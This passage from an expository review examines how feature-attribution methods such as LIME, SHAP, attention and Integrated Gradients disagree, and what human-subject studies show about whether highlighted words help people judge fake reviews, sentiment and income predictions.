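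This theorem does not prove that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey present it that way. Two complete and linear methods could agree perfectly and both leave the user guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues also state the result for continuous inputs and say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. Attributions can still mislead users about words. In the "not good" example, "good" has a positive Shapley value, yet deleting it makes a positive label more likely. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. For a question about one word, that can be as simple as deleting the word and running the model again.

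### When disagreement is a warning sign

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trace some disagreement to biases in the methods themselves. They cite the 2019 study as earlier evidence that methods assign more importance to certain kinds of words. To isolate these biases, they built texts of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset consisted only of full stops and commas in random order. Nothing in these texts could predict the label, so no position or token should have been ranked most important more often than another.

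They trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT ten times each from different random starting points, and recorded which token each of six methods ranked highest. The raw gradient was often the most biased towards particular positions. With ModernBERT on the full stops and commas, it was heavily biased towards the start of the text. On a scale from 0 (an even spread over positions) to 1, it scored 0.66, compared with 0.07 for LIME.

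In all six combinations of model and artificial dataset, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others' was also the furthest from an even spread. In four of the six, the same was true of the kinds of token chosen. Kamp and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained the models to recognise statements about cause and effect. They cautiously suggest that an outlying method is more likely to be unreliable.

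The link results partly from how it was measured. If most methods are close to an even spread, a method far from them will usually be far from an even spread too. A model trained on random labels may also have learned arbitrary preferences, which a faithful method would reveal. But the methods differed on the same trained models, so the models' preferences can't explain all of the disagreement.

The direct tests that Neely and colleagues recommend may not settle such cases. Kamp and colleagues tried two common ones. One deletes the top token, the other keeps only that token, and both measure how much the prediction changes. The change was near zero for every method, including the heavily biased one, because the models had learned nothing useful that removing tokens could disrupt.

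Sarpong and Commey propose several checks before treating a disagreement as substantive. Both methods should explain the same output, such as a probability, and use the same units as features, the same baseline, and the same way of representing absent words. They also suggest running each method with more computation to see how much of the difference is approximation error.

Some of the 2019 comparisons fail these checks. LIME and SHAP did not explain the same output of the SVM, and Lai and colleagues don't report running LIME with more altered copies. Their results therefore can't show whether any of the methods was unfaithful, or which one.

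Sarpong and Commey go too far when they say that disagreement between methods with different assumptions reflects those assumptions, "not the model". Leave-one-out and the Shapley value would give identical scores if the toy classifier only added up the effects of its words. They differ on "not good" because "not" reverses "good", so the disagreement here reveals something about the model.

### Models that generate text

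A text classifier has one label to explain, whereas a generative language model produces its output one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that importance scores for generative models have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things: the score to explain, what stays fixed, which part of the output is the target, how the model generates text, and which features can receive credit.

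Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help the model predict "noir", so an explanation that covers both the prompt and the earlier output may give them most of the credit. An explanation that covers only the prompt gives most of the credit to "black". Someone who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from needs the prompt-only explanation.

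The same method can give different explanations of the same token from the same model, depending on how it is set up. Nguyen measured this by applying Integrated Gradients to one model's answers to 120 questions. When every earlier token could receive importance, the tokens the model had generated received 29% of the total and the question received 25%. When only the prompt's tokens could receive importance, their ranking changed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.63 between the two versions. Explaining a token's probability instead of the logarithm of that probability also reordered the prompt's tokens, with a correlation of 0.47.

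The scores still carried information. One test deleted input tokens in order of importance and tracked the effect on the model's score for each generated token. Nguyen's rankings did better than random ones for 91% of the generated tokens.

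## Do the differences matter to people who use explanations?

Lai and Tan, who went on to co-write the 2019 comparison of methods, tested whether highlighted words help people decide in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018). They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each condition had 80 participants, who practised on three reviews and then judged 20 more, with a bonus for every correct answer. The model was a linear SVM, and the display highlighted the ten words with the largest coefficients in shades of blue, darker for more important words. It did not show which label a word supported, because that could have revealed the SVM's prediction.

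| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 |
| Highlighted words | 57.6 |
| Predicted label | 61.9 |
| Predicted label and two similar reviews | 69.7 |
| Predicted label and highlighted words | 72.5 |
| Predicted label and the model's accuracy | 74.6 |
| (SVM alone) | 87.0 |

The 57.6% comes from the slides of a later talk by Tan, *Towards Human-Centered Explanations of AI Predictions*. Highlights alone gave a small but statistically significant improvement over no help. Lai and Tan suspect that even this gain depended on the practice reviews. One practice review was a fake with "my" highlighted many times, and a participant described looking for reviews with the most "my" and "I".

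Highlights made more difference when people could also see the label, but part of the effect did not depend on which words were highlighted. Participants who saw the label with randomly chosen words highlighted followed it 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than those who saw only the label. With the real highlights, the figure was 78.7%, so the choice of words added about five percentage points. Similarly, people followed the label more often when told that the model was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy.

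The real highlights did little to help people catch the SVM's mistakes. Judging from the reported figures, participants followed about 79% of its correct labels and 74% of its wrong ones, a difference Lai and Tan did not find statistically significant. Highlights seem to have raised accuracy mainly by making people follow a model that was much better at the task than they were.

### A direct follow-up

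Lai and colleagues ended their 2019 comparison by asking whether people would make better decisions if the important words were more concentrated, meaning lower in entropy. In the most direct follow-up, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), Lai, Liu and Tan used the hotel reviews again and took their two ways of explaining BERT, final-layer attention and LIME, from the 2019 paper. They predicted that the SVM's words would help people more than BERT's, both because the SVM's had lower entropy and because linear models are commonly assumed to be easier to interpret.

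The "Chicago" in the title is a word that the SVM strongly associates with fake reviews. People who only imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city instead of specific places in it. A reader who sees "Chicago" highlighted is unlikely to guess this reason, so Lai, Liu and Tan designed short tutorials. In most of them, participants guessed the labels of ten training reviews. After each guess, they saw the true label, the model's label and the important words. Another tutorial listed guidelines from earlier research, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives.

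In Experiment 1, participants had no help after the tutorial, and their accuracy was about 60%. Every tutorial group did better than the untrained group, but only two of the five differences were statistically significant.

In Experiment 2, all participants received a tutorial, followed by different kinds of help. Unsigned highlights, all in blue, did not significantly improve accuracy over no help (p = 0.67). Signed highlights, with green for words that suggest a genuine review and red for words that suggest a fake, raised accuracy to about 70%. Adding the predicted label, the guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy did not significantly improve it further.

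Experiment 3 compared the explanations themselves, with 480 participants split evenly among six conditions. Participants saw ten highlighted words per review, chosen by SVM coefficients, BERT attention or BERT LIME, and never saw the predicted label. For each type of explanation, half the participants first completed a tutorial based on it.

Participants were most accurate with the SVM's words, less accurate with BERT LIME and least accurate with BERT attention, and all three differences were significant. The type of explanation accounted for about 13% of the variation in participants' accuracy (η² = 0.13), and training accounted for about 5%. BERT was the more accurate model, so a designer who chose a classifier by accuracy alone would have given people less useful highlights. Among participants who had the SVM tutorial, 85% also called it useful, a significantly higher share than for either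 BERT tutorial.

### Why did the SVM's words help more?

Experiment 3 shows that the choice of explanation can change how well people decide. It gives less evidence about why, because the three explanations differed in several ways at once.

The most obvious difference is colour. The attention highlights were unsigned and therefore all blue, while the SVM and LIME highlights were red and green. Experiment 2 had found that blue highlights were of little use even when they marked the SVM's words, so attention may have come last because its highlights lacked signs, regardless of how good its words were. Attention and LIME would otherwise have been a useful comparison, because they explained the same model and the 2019 study had found that BERT's methods agree little more than chance on hotel reviews. The experiment had no condition that showed LIME's words in blue, which would have separated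 the effect of the words from the effect of the colours.

Readers can also often guess the SVM's label by counting red and green words, without understanding any of them, because the SVM adds up its words' contributions. This would explain why adding the label helped so little in Experiment 2. For BERT, the colours come from LIME's linear approximation and may reveal the label less reliably, which could account for some of the SVM's lead over LIME.

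Another possible reason is consistency. With the SVM, "Chicago" has the same colour in every review, so what people learn in the tutorial carries over to new reviews. With LIME, a word's score can change from one review to the next. This consistency differs from low entropy, which only means that the same few words keep appearing on the lists.

Lai, Liu and Tan never varied entropy alone. Moving from the SVM to BERT changed the model, the method and the entropy together, so their result fits the idea that low entropy helps people but does not test it. XGBoost would have been a useful comparison because it had the lowest entropy in the 2019 paper. If low entropy were all that mattered, XGBoost's words should have helped people even more than the SVM's.

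Even with the best explanations, people were also much less accurate than the models. With training and highlights, their accuracy was about 70%. In Experiment 2, 26 of the 320 participants with signed highlights (8.1%) beat the SVM on their own 20 reviews. In Experiment 1, where participants had no help after the tutorial, hardly anyone did. The increase is encouraging, but with only 20 reviews each, some people will beat the model by luck.

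### Emulation and discovery

Before running these experiments, Lai, Liu and Tan watched 16 engineering students use the tutorials and interviewed them. All 12 who had studied highlighted examples were confused about why the words counted as genuine or deceptive. Many just memorised words, and some invented reasons to make them easier to remember. One could not "find a rhyme or reason" for the words, and another wanted to know "why exactly" the model considered a word deceptive. Even a faithful importance score cannot answer that question, because it can show that "Chicago" counts towards judging a review fake, but not how people write when they imagine a trip.

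Lai, Liu and Tan connect this difficulty to a distinction between two uses of machine learning, *emulation* and *discovery*, which are ends of a continuum. In emulation, a model learns to reproduce judgments that people already make well, such as naming the object in a photograph, and people can supply the correct labels. In discovery, the labels come from events in the world, such as whether a defendant on bail commits a crime, and the model may find patterns that nobody knew about.

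Tan uses sentiment as an example of emulation and fake reviews as an example of discovery, so the 2019 study included both kinds of task. Someone judging the sentiment of a restaurant review can ignore an odd highlight such as "park" and read the review. Someone looking for fake reviews has little judgment of their own to rely on, so they have no good way to notice a problem if a different method highlights different words. Disagreement between methods is therefore likely to do more harm in discovery tasks, which include many of the high-stakes decisions people want help with.

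### Why explanations need human intuitions

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022), which Tan co-wrote, turns this concern into a formal argument. It cites both deception studies but not the 2019 comparison of methods, so the link to that comparison is thematic.

Chen and colleagues distinguish three things that a person might understand about a text: its true label, the label the model gives it, and whether the model is wrong. Methods such as LIME and SHAP compute an explanation from the model alone. The explanation can help a person work out the predicted label if they cannot see it. If they can see it, Chen and colleagues prove that the explanation cannot improve their understanding of the true label or of the model's errors, unless they bring some knowledge of the task.

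The proof uses the fact that an explanation adds no information about the true label beyond what the text and the model already provide. It also assumes that the predicted label is the model's best guess. A person who knows nothing about the task therefore does best to follow the model every time, so the person and the model together cannot outperform the model alone.

Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who sorts texts by topic but understands no human language. If the display highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects this string of symbols with sports, but it can't tell whether the connection makes sense. A person who knows what basketball is can check whether the word is relevant and whether it points to the right label.

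But intuitions can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues say people would consider "Chicago" irrelevant to spotting fake reviews, which might make them suspect an error. Elsewhere they use the same word as an example of something surprising that people could learn from a model. In this collection of reviews, "Chicago" is a sign of a fake, so a reader who rejected predictions because of it would often reject correct ones.

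They also ran an experiment in which 242 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave only an age and education level. Participants saw an artificial model's prediction and which of the two features it supposedly relied on. For 106 of them, the display replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B" to remove any intuitions about income.

Participants without intuitions agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the others. This suggests that people without intuitions tend to go along with the model. Agreement was lower among the others partly because half of the predictions were designed to contradict common sense.

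A second comparison is more relevant to disagreement between methods. It used the 70 participants who believed that income rises with age and education and that education matters more. When a prediction fitted these beliefs, they agreed with it 90.7% of the time if the display highlighted education and 83.6% if it highlighted age. The predictions were the same and the profiles were nearly identical. This resembles two methods giving different reasons for one prediction, and here the reason alone shifted people's decisions by seven percentage points.

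The prediction affected agreement far more than the highlighted feature did. When the prediction contradicted these participants' beliefs, they agreed with it only 25.0% of the time when age was highlighted and 22.1% when education was highlighted. The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so it cannot show that a better choice of feature leads to better decisions. Chen and colleagues say that the experiment does not directly validate their theorems.

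### Letting people choose the words

In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to build people's intuitions into the display. They started from the idea that people rarely give every cause when they explain something, and instead pick the causes they think will be useful to the listener. Tan is again an author, but the paper does not cite the 2019 comparison, so this link is also thematic.

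The task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The model, a version of BERT, was trained on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes. Its accuracy was 85.2%. LIME chose ten words per review, and the display coloured them by label. Many of these words were ones such as "this", "is" and "movie", which fits the 2019 finding that post-hoc methods tend to pick a mix of words closer to that of the full text. A second, much simpler model learned from people's feedback which words they considered relevant to sentiment, and the display then greyed out the others.

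In the first study, with 118 participants, people gave their own feedback before judging 20 reviews. Compared with a control group that saw all of LIME's words in colour, they found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better, but they were not significantly more accurate and found the task more mentally demanding.

The second study had 161 participants and used feedback pooled from people in the first. When participants judged randomly chosen reviews, greying out words raised their accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8%. They also accepted fewer of the model's wrong predictions, 31.5% instead of 44.4%. But when participants judged the same 20 reviews as in the first study, greying out words made no significant difference, and the trend was slightly negative. Lai, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed sample, because mistakes in the first study were concentrated in two of its reviews.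 That is plausible, but only one result, from about 80 people, shows a gain in accuracy, while two show no benefit.

The size of the gain also depends on how often the model is wrong. Half of the predictions in these studies were wrong, compared with about 15% in the full test set. If people accepted right and wrong predictions at the same rates as in the studies, but only 15% of predictions were wrong, greying out words would raise their accuracy from about 88% to 91%, a gain of three points instead of seven. Both figures are above the model's own accuracy, but no group judged the reviews without the model, so we can't tell how accurate people would have been alone.

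The improvement probably happened because people's feedback filtered out some of the model's bad evidence. For wrong predictions, the share of coloured words that supported the correct label rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' argument that the extra information has to come from people. But the filtering also makes the explanations less faithful to the model. If BERT did rely on "this", a reader who skips the grey words will think that the model reasons more sensibly than it does. Lai, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this tension and kept the grey words visible to reduce it.

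Tan describes an experiment with Chao-Chun Hsu in which the method of selecting text also affected people's decisions. People read excerpts from the first ten reviews of two restaurants and guessed which would have the higher rating after 50 reviews, a task that people find very hard. Hsu and Tan's method selects sentences that lead the model to nearly the same prediction as the full text, while avoiding repetition and keeping a representative spread of opinions. People beat chance only with these excerpts, and did worse with sentences selected by attention or Integrated Gradients.

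### Reliance outside the laboratory

All of these experiments were short. Participants took about 11 minutes on average in Lai and Tan's study and a median of 3.3 minutes in the income experiment. People who work with a model for months may come to treat it differently. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They studied reliance on the tool's findings, not the effect of different explanations. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, though some still rejected about half and others almost none.
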